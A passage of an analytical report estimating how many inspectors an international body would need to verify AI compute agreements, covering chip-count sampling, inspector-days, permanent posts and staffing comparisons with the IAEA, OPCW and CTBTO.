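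Chip plants are the smallest group of sites. Scher names TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung among the handful of companies that make cutting-edge chips. Specialized memory makers and packaging plants might bring the total to about 20 sites. This number is an assumption, because no published proposal lists the plants.

A list of data centers leaves out the places chips pass through after they leave the plant. Server builders such as Super Micro and Dell build them into servers, and distributors and resellers pass them on. Epoch AI warns that installation can follow delivery by weeks or months. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If two months pass between shipment and first use, about 1.3 million H100-equivalents of this one chip family are in warehouses, trucks or unfinished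 halls at any time, nearly as much as Colossus 2 contains. Inspectors would also have to visit warehouses and assemblers, or accept that they can't account for chips in transit.

Some chips leave this route. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with smuggling. At the draft treaty's price of about $500,000 for 16, $3 billion would buy nearly 100,000 H100s. Inspectors who checked only declared sites would miss any smuggled chips.

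### Growth in compute and growth in sites

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, but the number of sites should grow more slowly. From 2019 to 2024, the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so the computing power of these systems grew about 2.6-fold a year. If new data centers kept growing at that rate, each year's new chips would fit into about as many new sites as the year before. The record for a single site has risen even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, which Epoch expects to be complete in 2028, would have nearly twice the power of Colossus 2 today.

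A threshold in H100-equivalents works against this, because fewer chips are needed to reach it as chips improve. Broadcom's 2 million H100-equivalents were about 800,000 TPUs, so each TPU counts as about 2.5 H100s, and 4,000 of them reach the threshold of 10,000. If performance per chip keeps rising 1.6-fold a year, about 1,600 chips will be enough two years from now. If negotiators left the threshold unchanged, inspectors would have more small sites to cover every year.

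### A chip count, step by step

Inspectors have to count chips on site because outside estimates are too imprecise. Epoch's estimate of a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and satellite images cannot show the number or type of chips indoors.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe such a check in detail. They wrote it for the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, but think that similar checks could help monitor international AI agreements. Adapted to an inspectorate, the visit goes as follows:

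1. The operator sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving records, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors.
2. An analyst compares these papers with the inspectorate's own records and draws a random sample of serial numbers, which the operator does not see in advance.
3. On arrival, the inspectors check that the people who meet them are the people on the list.
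4. They find each chip in the sample, read its serial number, examine the label for signs of tampering, and test whether the equipment works.
5. They take photographs stamped with the time and location and save images of the matching inventory records.
6. They write a report that lists the chips they checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and the follow-up they recommend.

Steps 3 and 4 respond to a 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators staged non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers they had already shipped. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. An inspector who checked only the stickers would have passed the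 site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger test, in which a switched-on chip proves its identity by attestation, but they note that it takes more time and resources.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to check every chip to notice that some are gone. Suppose a share f of the chips on the inventory is missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − f, and n chips picked at random are all present with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability p of finding at least one missing chip is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n. Solving for n gives the sample size:

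n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

For a 95 percent chance of detection when 1 percent of the chips are missing, inspectors need to check ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 299 chips after rounding up. The table shows how this number changes with the chance of detection and the share of chips missing, both of which the parties have to choose.

| Share of chips missing | Sample for 50% detection | Sample for 95% detection | Sample for 99% detection |
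|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not include the total number of chips, which matters only slightly. Inspectors do not check the same chip twice, so each chip they find in place makes the next one a little more likely to be missing. If 1 percent of chips are missing, inspectors must check about 294 at a site with 10,000 chips, or 299 at a site with a million, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If 0.1 percent are missing, they must check about 2,590 at the smaller site and 2,990 at the larger one. A count at Colossus 2 is therefore hardly more work than a count at a site a hundredth of its size.

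But at a site as large as Colossus 2, 1 percent is nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents, enough to make up a declarable site by itself. Negotiators might prefer to fix an absolute amount that inspectors must be able to detect, such as 10,000 H100-equivalents. If all the chips at a site were equally fast, inspectors would then need to sample 441 chips at Colossus 2 but only 29 at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The halt agreement sets a much harder goal. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 16 chips had left a site with 57,000, inspectors would have to check about 9,700 of them. Sealing the racks and watching the doors would be better than checking that many chips.

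The formula also assumes that inspectors always notice when a chip they check is missing. If half of the replicas were good enough to fool them, the sample needed to detect 1 percent missing would rise from 299 to 598. A sample drawn from the inventory also cannot reveal chips that the operator never listed. To look for those, inspectors also have to choose racks on the floor and check that their contents are on the list.

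Honest operators will fail some checks too, because chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. If that rate held elsewhere, an inventory three months old would be wrong for about 0.11 percent of the chips. Inspectors who checked 299 chips against it would find at least one mismatch caused by a replacement on more than a quarter of their visits. Searching for a 0.1 percent loss would be almost pointless, since ordinary replacements would produce as many mismatches as the violation. The operator would have to log every replacement as it happened, and inspectors would have to check the log.

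### From chips to inspector-days

The time needed to check a sample depends on how the chips are spread over the building. Epoch assumes that computing hardware draws 1.74 watts for every watt the chips draw, so a 100-megawatt site with 1,000-watt chips would hold about 57,000 chips. At 72 chips per rack, as in a current Nvidia system, they would fill about 800 racks. A random sample of 299 chips would be scattered over about 250 racks, and a sample of 2,995 over nearly all of them. Checking 299 chips in five racks would be much quicker but much less informative, because a thief would probably take whole racks.

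No one seems to have published how long it takes to inspect a chip, so the table below compares five minutes per chip with ten. It assumes two pairs of inspectors, each pair spending seven hours a day on the floor, with one person handling the equipment and the other recording. Each visit also includes two days for travel, the opening meeting, questions about discrepancies and the closing report.

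| Sample | Minutes per chip | Days on the floor | Length of visit in days | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 299 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 2,995 | 5 | 18 | 20 | 80 |
| 2,995 | 10 | 36 | 38 | 152 |

If reading a serial number means sliding a server out of its rack and interrupting its work, even ten minutes may not be enough. Doubling the time per chip increases the inspector-days for the smaller sample by only half, because the two fixed days stay the same. A sample ten times as large takes five to six times as many inspector-days. Parties that wanted to detect a loss of 0.1 percent would therefore have a strong reason to pay for seals on the racks.

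The number of inspectors follows from the number of visits:

inspectors = sites × visits per year × team size × days per visit / field days per inspector per year

With 200 sites, four visits a year, teams of four and four days per visit, the inspectorate needs 12,800 inspector-days a year. If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, it needs 128 inspectors. About 13 teams would be in the field on any working day.

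The 100 field days are an assumption. Someone who works 1,700 hours a year has about 212 eight-hour days, so 100 days in the field would leave 112 for preparing visits, writing reports and training. At 60 field days the inspectorate would need 213 inspectors, and at 140 it would need 91. The inspection rates of the IAEA and the OPCW would be a check on the 100-day assumption.

The example's 200 sites are close to the lowest estimate above. Because the sample barely changes with the size of the site, small sites take almost as many inspector-days as large ones. On the same assumptions, 500 sites would take 320 inspectors and 1,100 sites would take about 700.

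Visits could also be more or less frequent, depending on how long a violation may go unnoticed. If 10,000 H100s disappeared the day after a visit and ran at 40 percent of peak speed, they could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the next visit three months later. That is three times the threshold for declaring a training run under the workload-checking agreement. Monthly visits would cut the figure to about 10^25 and raise the number of inspectors from 128 to 384. Alternatively, 15 inspectors could make 90 random visits a year, enough for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of five violators among 200 sites. This might deter a cautious government, but any single site could go unvisited for years.

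### Permanent posts

Some tasks cannot wait for the next visit. Under a halt agreement, someone has to confirm that idle chips stay off, and monitors at chip plants have to track the chips as they come off the line. Filling one post day and night takes 24 × 7 × 52 = 8,736 hours a year. A full-time employee on a 40-hour week has 2,080 paid hours a year, and about 1,700 remain after leave, public holidays, illness and training. The 1,700 is an assumption, though not an unusual one. Each post therefore needs 8,736 / 1,700 = 5.1 people, or about 5.5 if each eight-hour shift overlaps with the next by half an hour so that the inspectors can brief each other.

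Two posts at each of 50 sites would therefore need about 510 people, four times the 128 inspectors who visit 200 sites. One permanent post takes as much inspector time as 32 four-day visits a year by a team of four. A post makes sense where inspectors would otherwise have to return every week or two, or where the activity they want to detect takes only hours. If 20 chip, memory and packaging plants had two posts each, monitoring production would take about 205 people.

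The posts may need more people than this. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk to monitor its gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. At 5.1 people per post, thirty inspectors could keep almost six posts filled, about three times as many as the example allows for each site. It is unclear how the thirty divided their shifts. If thirty were on site at any moment and others replaced them during leave, the total staff was larger. At thirty inspectors per site, 20 chip plants would need 600 people and 50 data centers would need 1,500.

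The job at Votkinsk was also simpler because inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile. AI chips fit in a suitcase, and a data center receives deliveries and sends out broken parts all the time. Inspectors at the gate would have to search far more traffic, or combine gate checks with seals and cameras inside the building.

An inspectorate would need fewer people if its inspectors worked like the resident inspectors of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whom Scher takes as a model for auditors. They work at their plants full time but are not on duty around the clock. A post staffed for eight hours each weekday takes 2,080 hours a year, or 1.2 people, so two such posts at 50 sites would need about 122 people, compared with 510 for round-the-clock posts. Resident inspectors get to know a site and its staff, and can look into something odd the same morning, which a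 visiting team cannot do.

The comparison is imperfect because the Commission regulates American companies under American law and can fine them or shut them down. An international inspector would face an operator whose own government might be the violator and might act at night. Daytime residents would be enough only if seals and cameras reliably recorded what happened while they were away. At a chip plant that runs day and night, the inspectorate would probably still have to pay inspectors for all three shifts.

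## Staffing at the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO

Planners usually model an AI inspectorate on these three bodies, which do different kinds of work. IAEA inspectors return to the same nuclear sites year after year. OPCW inspectors visit a small sample of the world's chemical plants. The CTBTO monitors for nuclear explosions with a network of sensors and has never carried out a real on-site inspection. A staffing ratio from one of them therefore reflects one kind of work, which may have little in common with checking chips.

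### The IAEA's workload and budget

In 2024, IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,300 sites in 190 states, according to the agency. These checks, which the IAEA calls safeguards, cover sites ranging from power reactors and fuel plants to hospitals and laboratories that hold small amounts of nuclear material. In 2025, inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 sites, again in 190 states, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, which took the figures from the agency's newest safeguards statement. That year the agency also verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

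The number of IAEA verifications has hardly changed for years. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives 2,843 for 2017 and 3,011 for 2018, when inspectors covered 1,314 sites. The average site received about 2.3 verifications in 2018 and 2.1 in 2025. Short-notice work has been a small part of the job even at the IAEA, which has the most practice in it. In 2018, 183 verifications, or 6 percent, were visits that the agency can make at 24 hours' notice, or in some cases two hours'.

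IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. If the agency counts each inspector's days separately, that averages about 4.7 inspector-days per verification and 11 per site per year. The smaller chip count in the previous section took 16 inspector-days, more than three times the IAEA average per verification. Part of the gap may come from travel, which the chip count includes and the IAEA figure may not. The IAEA also makes many short visits to places with little to check, which lowers its average.

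Member states gave the IAEA €171.4 million a year for nuclear verification in 2026 and 2027, or 39 percent of its operating budget, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The secretariat had asked for an increase to match inflation, but member states agreed only to keep the sum unchanged. The table shows how the agency divides the money for 2026.

| Purpose | € million | Share of verification budget |
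|---|---|---|
| Three inspection divisions, each covering a group of states | 68.6 | 40.0% |
| Cameras, seals and other instruments | 25.0 | 14.6% |
| Information and communication technology | 18.2 | 10.6% |
| Management, evaluation and shared services | 18.0 | 10.5% |
| Information analysis | 14.4 | 8.4% |
| Analysis of samples | 12.6 | 7.4% |
| Methods, planning and training | 9.5 | 5.5% |
| Special mandates in Iran and North Korea | 3.2 | 1.9% |
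| Special projects | 1.9 | 1.1% |

For every euro the inspection divisions spend, the rest of the verification program spends about €1.50, so an estimate that counted only people in the field would miss more than half of the cost.

The agency also lists €40.2 million of verification work for 2026 that it can do only if donors pay for it. Of this, €1.4 million is for the inspection divisions, €8.7 million for instruments and €7.8 million for information technology. The IAEA puts its legal obligations first when money is short, which protects inspections and leaves much of the equipment to voluntary contributions. An AI inspectorate with the same rules might have enough inspectors but too few engineers to maintain their tools.

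### Estimating the IAEA's staff from its budget

The budget allows a rough estimate of the number of verification staff. If salaries and benefits take 70 percent of the money and an average post costs €140,000 a year, the IAEA has about 860 people working on verification. The estimate falls to about 750 if a post costs €160,000 and rises to about 1,000 if it costs €120,000. On the same assumptions, the three inspection divisions have about 340 people. Some of them are managers, evaluators and assistants. If three quarters are inspectors, there are about 260 inspectors, or 30 percent of the verification staff.

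This estimate suggests that the assumption of 100 field days a year for a compute inspector is too high. If 260 inspectors share 14,000 days, each spends about 54 days at sites. At 100 days each, the IAEA would need only 140 inspectors, about two fifths of the staff of the divisions that mainly do inspections, which seems too few. Counting travel days would raise the figure of 54, but 60 to 80 field days a year still looks more realistic than 100. At 60 days, the earlier examples would need about two thirds more inspectors.

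Verification staff also rely on agency-wide services. The IAEA spends €94.6 million a year on policy, management and administration, including lawyers, translators, recruiters and building security. If programs shared this cost in proportion to their size, verification would carry about €47 million, equal to 28 percent of its own budget. Increasing staff by the same percentage would bring the total from 860 to about 1,100. An independent inspectorate would have to employ these people itself or pay another organization for the work.

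### The OPCW

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They verify compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. For most of the organization's history, inspectors mainly kept continuous watch at the plants where states destroyed their declared chemical weapons and made short visits to commercial chemical plants to compare operations with declarations. The continuous monitoring largely ended in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles. Inspectors still visit commercial plants, investigate alleged chemical attacks, and check old weapons that states find and weapons that states abandoned abroad.

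Watching a state destroy weapons requires permanent posts, but only until the weapons are gone. Under a halt agreement, inspectors who witness the destruction of surplus chips would likewise be needed only until the chips were destroyed. Those who confirm that idle chips stay off would have no end date, because the owner could switch the chips on again at any time.

Suppose the OPCW employs about 500 people and carries out 240 industry inspections a year, roughly its program before the pandemic, with about 5,000 plants open to inspection. Inspectors would then be a fifth of its staff, and an average plant could expect a visit about once in 20 years. The convention's designers accepted that most plants would go unvisited for long periods, because the chance of a visit was supposed to deter violations. An AI agreement could accept similar gaps for small data centers, but probably not for the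 few that can train a frontier model within weeks.

The OPCW also limits how long its staff may serve, to seven years according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who believe that the limit drives experienced people away. With 100 inspectors, a seven-year limit means replacing at least 14 a year. If training a replacement took a year, about 14 people on the payroll would always be unable to inspect alone. The limit would do less harm in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly, since new recruits would bring recent experience from industry. But an AI inspectorate would still need people who remember how a particular site looked three years earlier.

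### The CTBTO

The CTBTO already runs most of the system for verifying the nuclear test ban treaty, which has not taken effect because it still needs ratification by several states, including the United States and China. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive particles in the air.

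Three groups do the technical work, and the size of each depends on something different:

- *Sensor staff* install, repair and replace equipment. Their workload grows with the number of stations and the harshness of the places where they stand, although local operators do much of the daily upkeep.
- *Data analysts* in Vienna examine the signals. Computers sort the data first, and analysts then correct the results and produce the bulletins that governments receive. Their workload grows with the number of earthquakes, mine blasts and other events that computers cannot settle alone.
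- *On-site inspection staff* prepare procedures, equipment and training for inspections that can begin only after the treaty takes effect.

The CTBTO has no standing force of inspectors. If the treaty were in force and members approved an inspection, the organization would assemble a team of trained experts, many of whom would normally work for their own governments. The treaty's protocol allows no more than 40 team members in the inspected country at once, except during drilling. An inspection may last 60 days, and members may extend it by up to 70 more days.

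Forty people for 130 days would be 5,200 inspector-days, more than a third of the days IAEA inspectors spent at all nuclear sites in 2023. No organization could fit that into its normal schedule without canceling other work. A challenge inspection of an AI data center would probably be much shorter, because inspectors would know which building to search and would not have to look for traces underground. Even so, it makes more sense to keep a list of trained outsiders for rare inspections than to employ a full team to wait for them.

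The remote monitoring that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for AI would borrow the CTBTO's approach and combine electricity-grid data, semiconductor export records, cloud usage patterns, and measurements that operators volunteer. It would need many analysts and few inspectors. Unlike the CTBTO, which designs its network of seismic stations and receives the data directly, the AI network would depend on data owned by grid operators and cloud companies. If they delivered the data late or in incompatible formats, analysts would spend much of their time repairing it, and if a government told them to stop, the network could no longer monitor that country.

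### How the denominator changes the answer

The table compares the three bodies. The IAEA staff numbers are the estimates above and include a share of the agency's administration. The OPCW figures for total staff, plants and inspections are the assumptions given earlier, and the CTBTO's staff of 300 is also an assumption. The 187 states listed for the CTBTO are those that have signed the treaty.

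| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,100 | 500 | 300 |
| Inspectors | 260 | 100 | No standing force |
| Inspectors as a share of staff | 24% | 20% | – |
| States | 190 | 193 | 187 |
| Sites or monitoring facilities | 1,400 | 5,000 | 337 |
| Inspections a year | 3,000 | 240 | 0 |
| Staff per state | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Staff per site or facility | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Staff per inspection | 0.4 | 2.1 | – |

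The IAEA has about twice as many staff per state as the OPCW and eight times as many per site, but only about a sixth as many per inspection, so which body looks leaner depends on the measure. The share of staff who are inspectors varies less, at between a fifth and a quarter, and is probably the most useful figure in the table for an AI inspectorate. However, it rests on several assumptions, and the CTBTO runs a verification system with no standing inspectors.

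Using the IAEA's staffing ratios to predict the number of OPCW inspectors shows how large the error can be. The IAEA has about 0.19 inspectors per site, which would give the OPCW 930 inspectors for its 5,000 plants. The IAEA's 1.4 inspectors per state would give about 260, and its 0.09 inspectors per inspection would give 21. The OPCW actually has about 100 inspectors, so the predictions range from a fifth of the actual number to nine times it. The two organizations do fairly similar work, sending international officials to industrial sites to check declarations, and nothing suggests that the same ratios would predict better for data centers.

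The site ratio fails because the two bodies have chosen to visit sites at different rates. IAEA inspectors carry out about two verifications a year per site, while OPCW inspectors reach a plant about once in 20 years. The inspection ratio fails because an OPCW inspection uses a larger team and because the OPCW keeps people for other missions. Planners could fix the first problem by deciding how often inspectors should visit before choosing a ratio, and the second by comparing inspector-days instead of inspections. But they would then have to estimate visits and team sizes themselves, which means adding up tasks instead of applying a ratio.

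Budgets raise the same difficulty. Divided by the 2025 workload, the IAEA's verification funding for 2026 comes to about €57,000 per verification, €122,000 per site or €900,000 per state. The average per state is especially misleading. In June 2025, 99 states had small quantities protocols, which simplify safeguards for states with little or no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). If those states cost nothing, the average for the others would be almost €1.9 million. Computing power is at least as unevenly spread. Most states would have no site to declare under a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, so adding 50 of them to an AI agreement would create legal work but almost no inspection work.

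### How the IAEA divides its effort among states

The IAEA plans inspections for each state as a whole rather than setting a fixed number per site. A group of staff lists the routes a state could take to obtain material for a nuclear weapon, such as diverting declared fuel or building a secret enrichment plant, and estimates how long each would take. The agency calls a route near-term if the state could complete it within two years, medium-term if it would take two to five years, and long-term if it would take longer. It sets higher detection goals for shorter routes and for those that use more sensitive material, so it checks them more often and more intensively.

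The group then chooses the measures that would meet those goals at the lowest cost. It can plan several checks or visits to neighboring sites for one trip. Some goals need no visit, since analysts in Vienna can look for signs of secret work in trade records and satellite images. Several levels of managers and a committee review the plan before the head of safeguards approves it. By mid-2025 the agency had written or updated such plans for 45 states under its latest method.

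An AI inspectorate could adapt this approach by listing the routes to a forbidden training run. A state might secretly use a declared cluster, split the run across many small clusters, assemble smuggled chips or rent computing power abroad. A country with 500 H100s would need almost 16 years to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed, so inspectors could forgo regular visits there. The IAEA's time categories would need rescaling, because a large cluster can finish such a run in weeks or months and every route that matters might count as near-term.

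The state may also be the wrong unit for planning inspections. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and some of their data centers are abroad. If one company could split a run among sites in several countries, an inspectorate that planned country by country would see only part of it. Planning by company as well would solve this, but headquarters staff would have to write a second set of plans.

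Planning by state addresses the complaint that site ratios treat a hospital like a reprocessing plant, but it doesn't independently measure how many staff are needed for verification. Under the new method, expected field verifications stayed the same or fell in almost all states, with limited increases in a few. The IAEA says this was consistent with the need to stay within existing resources. The agency's staffing therefore depends partly on what its members are willing to pay, and an AI agreement that copied the resulting ratio would also copy the effects of that budget limit.

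### Iran: many staff and no access

The IAEA budgeted €10.5 million for ordinary safeguards in Iran in 2026, through a separate Office for Verification in Iran. This is 15 percent of the money for the inspection divisions and about 34 times the average for the other states. On the earlier assumptions about staff costs, it would pay for about 50 people. The agency set aside another €2.3 million to monitor Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear agreement and listed €4.6 million more that donors would have to provide.

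An AI agreement might produce a similar outlier. If members suspected one country of secretly training a banned model, the inspectorate could suddenly need dozens of people for that country alone, and it would have none to spare if its staffing plan had spread inspectors evenly across countries.

But the staff could do little without access. In June 2025, military attacks damaged several Iranian nuclear facilities, and the agency lost access to them. It asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated design information on the damaged plants (IAEA, 2026). In September, the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. By November, inspectors had returned to almost all the facilities that the attacks had not affected, the IAEA (2025) told its Board of Governors. In March 2026, the agency confirmed that Iran had kept the unaffected sites open but had given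 neither reports on the attacked sites nor access to them (IAEA, 2026).

On 29 January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that, without declarations and access, it could not rule out that declared material had gone missing. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). Later that month the agency stopped all field verification in the country because of the military conflict. Its inspectors made one visit in the following months, to the Bushehr nuclear power plant around the start of June.

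Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board on 8 June that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge as a result. It no longer had an unbroken record of the location of 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors had been unable to verify since June 2025. Outside Bushehr, the agency could not carry out its duties under the safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2026). Later that month, Grossi said he expected inspections to resume soon (Jairoudieh, 2026).

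The agency wrote its 2026 budget before field work stopped, so the €10.5 million is planned, not actual, spending. Twice as many inspectors assigned to Iran would not have found the uranium. Headquarters analysts could study satellite pictures of the damaged plants, but pictures do not show how many kilograms are in a container. Losing access could be worse for an AI inspectorate, because chips are easier to move than a uranium enrichment plant and a few weeks without cameras or inspectors would be enough for a large cluster to complete a forbidden run.

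Remote equipment can reduce the damage, but only while it keeps working and the state lets it run and transmit. In Ukraine, cameras and unattended sensors preserved much of the IAEA's knowledge of sites that inspectors struggled to reach.

The agency also budgets €0.9 million a year to maintain plans and training for a return to North Korea, where it has had no inspectors since 2009. That is enough for four or five people on the same assumptions, and it is a cheap way to preserve knowledge. A compute inspectorate could do something similar after a government expelled its teams, but its plans would go out of date much faster, because the chips and buildings might be completely different by the time inspectors returned.

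### Whose inspectors they would be

Scaling from the three bodies assumes that AI inspectors would work for an international organization, but arms control has also used other arrangements. Researchers at a workshop run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre found that the parties inspected each other in 53 percent of the multilateral mechanisms in their data, according to *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues. Another 26 percent used inspectors from a body that the treaty created, and 21 percent borrowed them from an existing organization.

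Treaties assign international bodies nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, but only 21 percent of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters most when one state suspects another. Thirteen cases are few, and the data describe what treaties provide for, not which inspections took place. Still, the finding fits the practical reason for having a neutral body, since a government can easily dismiss a rival's accusation.

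The researchers also found that inspectors from international institutions have access to broader areas, while inspectors from the other party to an agreement examine particular items in more depth. An international body would therefore need people who can survey a whole data center, and a bilateral agreement would need a few experts who can examine a specific rack. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments oversee their own laboratories under near-term agreements and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Under this plan, national governments would employ the first inspectors, and an international body could start with a small staff to compare national reports.

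Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom parties send to each other, possibly because a permanent body can spread the cost of cameras and data links over many sites and years. The finding supports including a large technical staff in any estimate based on an international body. Estimates for a bilateral agreement could leave out much of that staff, but the two governments would then have to spend more on their own satellites and intelligence services, and that spending would not appear in any inspectorate's budget.

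The danger of a technology is a poor guide to how many inspectors governments will accept. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, the use of national surveillance, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.8, while the Open Skies treaty on observation flights scored 36.5. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain such cases better than danger does.

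Judging by the highest scores, intensive verification also need not require a large staff. New START scored 56.8 with 18 inspections a year, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for which the IAEA maintained its expensive operation, scored 48.8. The researchers chose the weights behind these scores, and readers can change them. But under most weights that favor deep access, a few well-prepared inspections would score higher than many shallow ones.

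### Whether the ratios carry over to AI

The IAEA is an imperfect model because an AI inspectorate would probably have fewer and larger sites. The IAEA has 1,400 sites, while the earlier estimates ranged from a few hundred AI data centers to more than 1,000. The example with four visits a year gave each data center 64 inspector-days, six times the IAEA's average per site. But IAEA sites vary widely. At Rokkasho in Japan, the agency helps to run a laboratory inside the site, and it budgets €0.8 million a year to prepare safeguards for a Japanese fuel plant that will not be finished until about 2028. A large data center is more like these plants than like a hospital with a few grams of uranium. Ratios from the IAEA's biggest sites would therefore be a better guide than its overall average, but an AI inspectorate might not have years to prepare if a developer could fill a new hall with chips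 in months.

Dual use poses a different problem, since inspectors may have to judge what a permitted machine is being used for. Uranium also has civilian and military uses, but IAEA inspectors check whether all the material is where the state says it is, rather than trying to infer the state's intentions. Counting chips works the same way, so the IAEA's ratios transfer best to a chip-counting agreement. They transfer poorly to an agreement on workloads, under which someone has to judge what a computation is for. The agency spends 8 percent of its verification budget on analyzing information and 7 percent on samples, and a body that checked training runs would almost certainly need larger shares for the corresponding work.

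A study of individual tools leads to a similar conclusion. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states. She rated a shared database of public information highly feasible and voluntary reporting by developers moderately feasible. Compulsory hardware inventories, the counterpart of the IAEA's lists of nuclear material, received a low rating because no central body exists to demand them. This rating is for the near term, and an agreement that created an inspectorate would remove the obstacle. Until then, the parts of the IAEA that are easiest to copy are those that need the fewest staff. IAEA analysts each spend five minutes to an hour a day maintaining their database of public sources. At half an hour each, 100 analysts would do the work of about six full-time employees.

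AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. The IAEA began a project to make its state plans more consistent in 2019, finished it in 2023 and was still applying the method to more states in 2025. Over those six years, developers released several generations of AI models. The agency spends about €6.5 million a year, less than 4 percent of its verification budget, on new inspection concepts and instruments. An AI inspectorate would need to spend a larger share of its budget on this work, because a procedure that took six years to introduce would be out of date by the time it was in use. Reading serial numbers and checking seals will probably still work for many generations of chips, but a test of whether a program is training or inference may fail as soon as developers change how they train models.

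Protecting commercial secrets might lengthen each visit. The IAEA protects nuclear plants' secrets by keeping declarations confidential and agreeing on practical arrangements with the state in advance. Data centers' secrets are easier to steal, and an inspector with a copy of a model's weights could give a competitor the product of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The operator would want escorts, covered screens and equipment checks, and the inspectorate would need its own security staff. The IAEA budgets €2.1 million a year for the security of its verification work, just over 1 percent of the verification budget, which is probably too low a share for AI. Counting chips raises this problem less than checking code does, because a serial number contains no information about a model. Wan and colleagues expect deep access to systems and training data to be much harder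 to justify for AI than it was for weapons, so governments might refuse the checks that need the most specialists.

Salary differences also complicate ratios based on money. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate with the IAEA's budget could therefore hire far fewer people than the IAEA if it had to match industry pay for even a minority of posts.

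The ratios are weakest as a guide to inspecting the United States and China, which have most of the known AI computing power and where an inspectorate would therefore do most of its work. Almost all of the IAEA's experience with intensive inspection comes from states without nuclear weapons. In the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), it checks only selected facilities. It budgets €1.5 million a year for all five, less than 1 percent of its verification money and about a seventh of the sum for Iran.

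Bilateral treaties provide a precedent for intrusive inspection. American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's missile plants, and the two countries' treaties have some of the highest scores in Wan and colleagues' comparison. Each side accepted the intrusion because it gained the same access in return. Those treaties covered a limited number of military sites, all controlled by governments. American data centers mostly belong to private companies, which would bear the burden of inspections without receiving anything from the Chinese side.

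## The professions needed and what each would do

The staff lists of the existing bodies are little help, so planners have to work out the mix of professions from the tasks. Many of the 18 tasks listed earlier, such as reading a serial number or replacing a camera, need only someone who follows a procedure carefully. The rest depend on judgments that take years of training in one field, so the inspectorate needs chip and data-center specialists, cryptographers and security engineers, machine-learning engineers, and arms-control analysts.

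*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) separates inspectors from assessors. Inspectors examine buildings and equipment on site. Assessors examine information, such as code, training data or a model, and judge whether it complies with the agreement. Chip specialists are inspectors, and machine-learning engineers are mostly assessors. Operators would find inspectors easier to accept. Harack and colleagues think that a person who walks through a data center without instruments is very unlikely to learn a serious secret, because they can see only the layout, the inventory and the connections. An assessor who reads training code may learn information that would be valuable to a competitor.

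### Chip and data-center specialists

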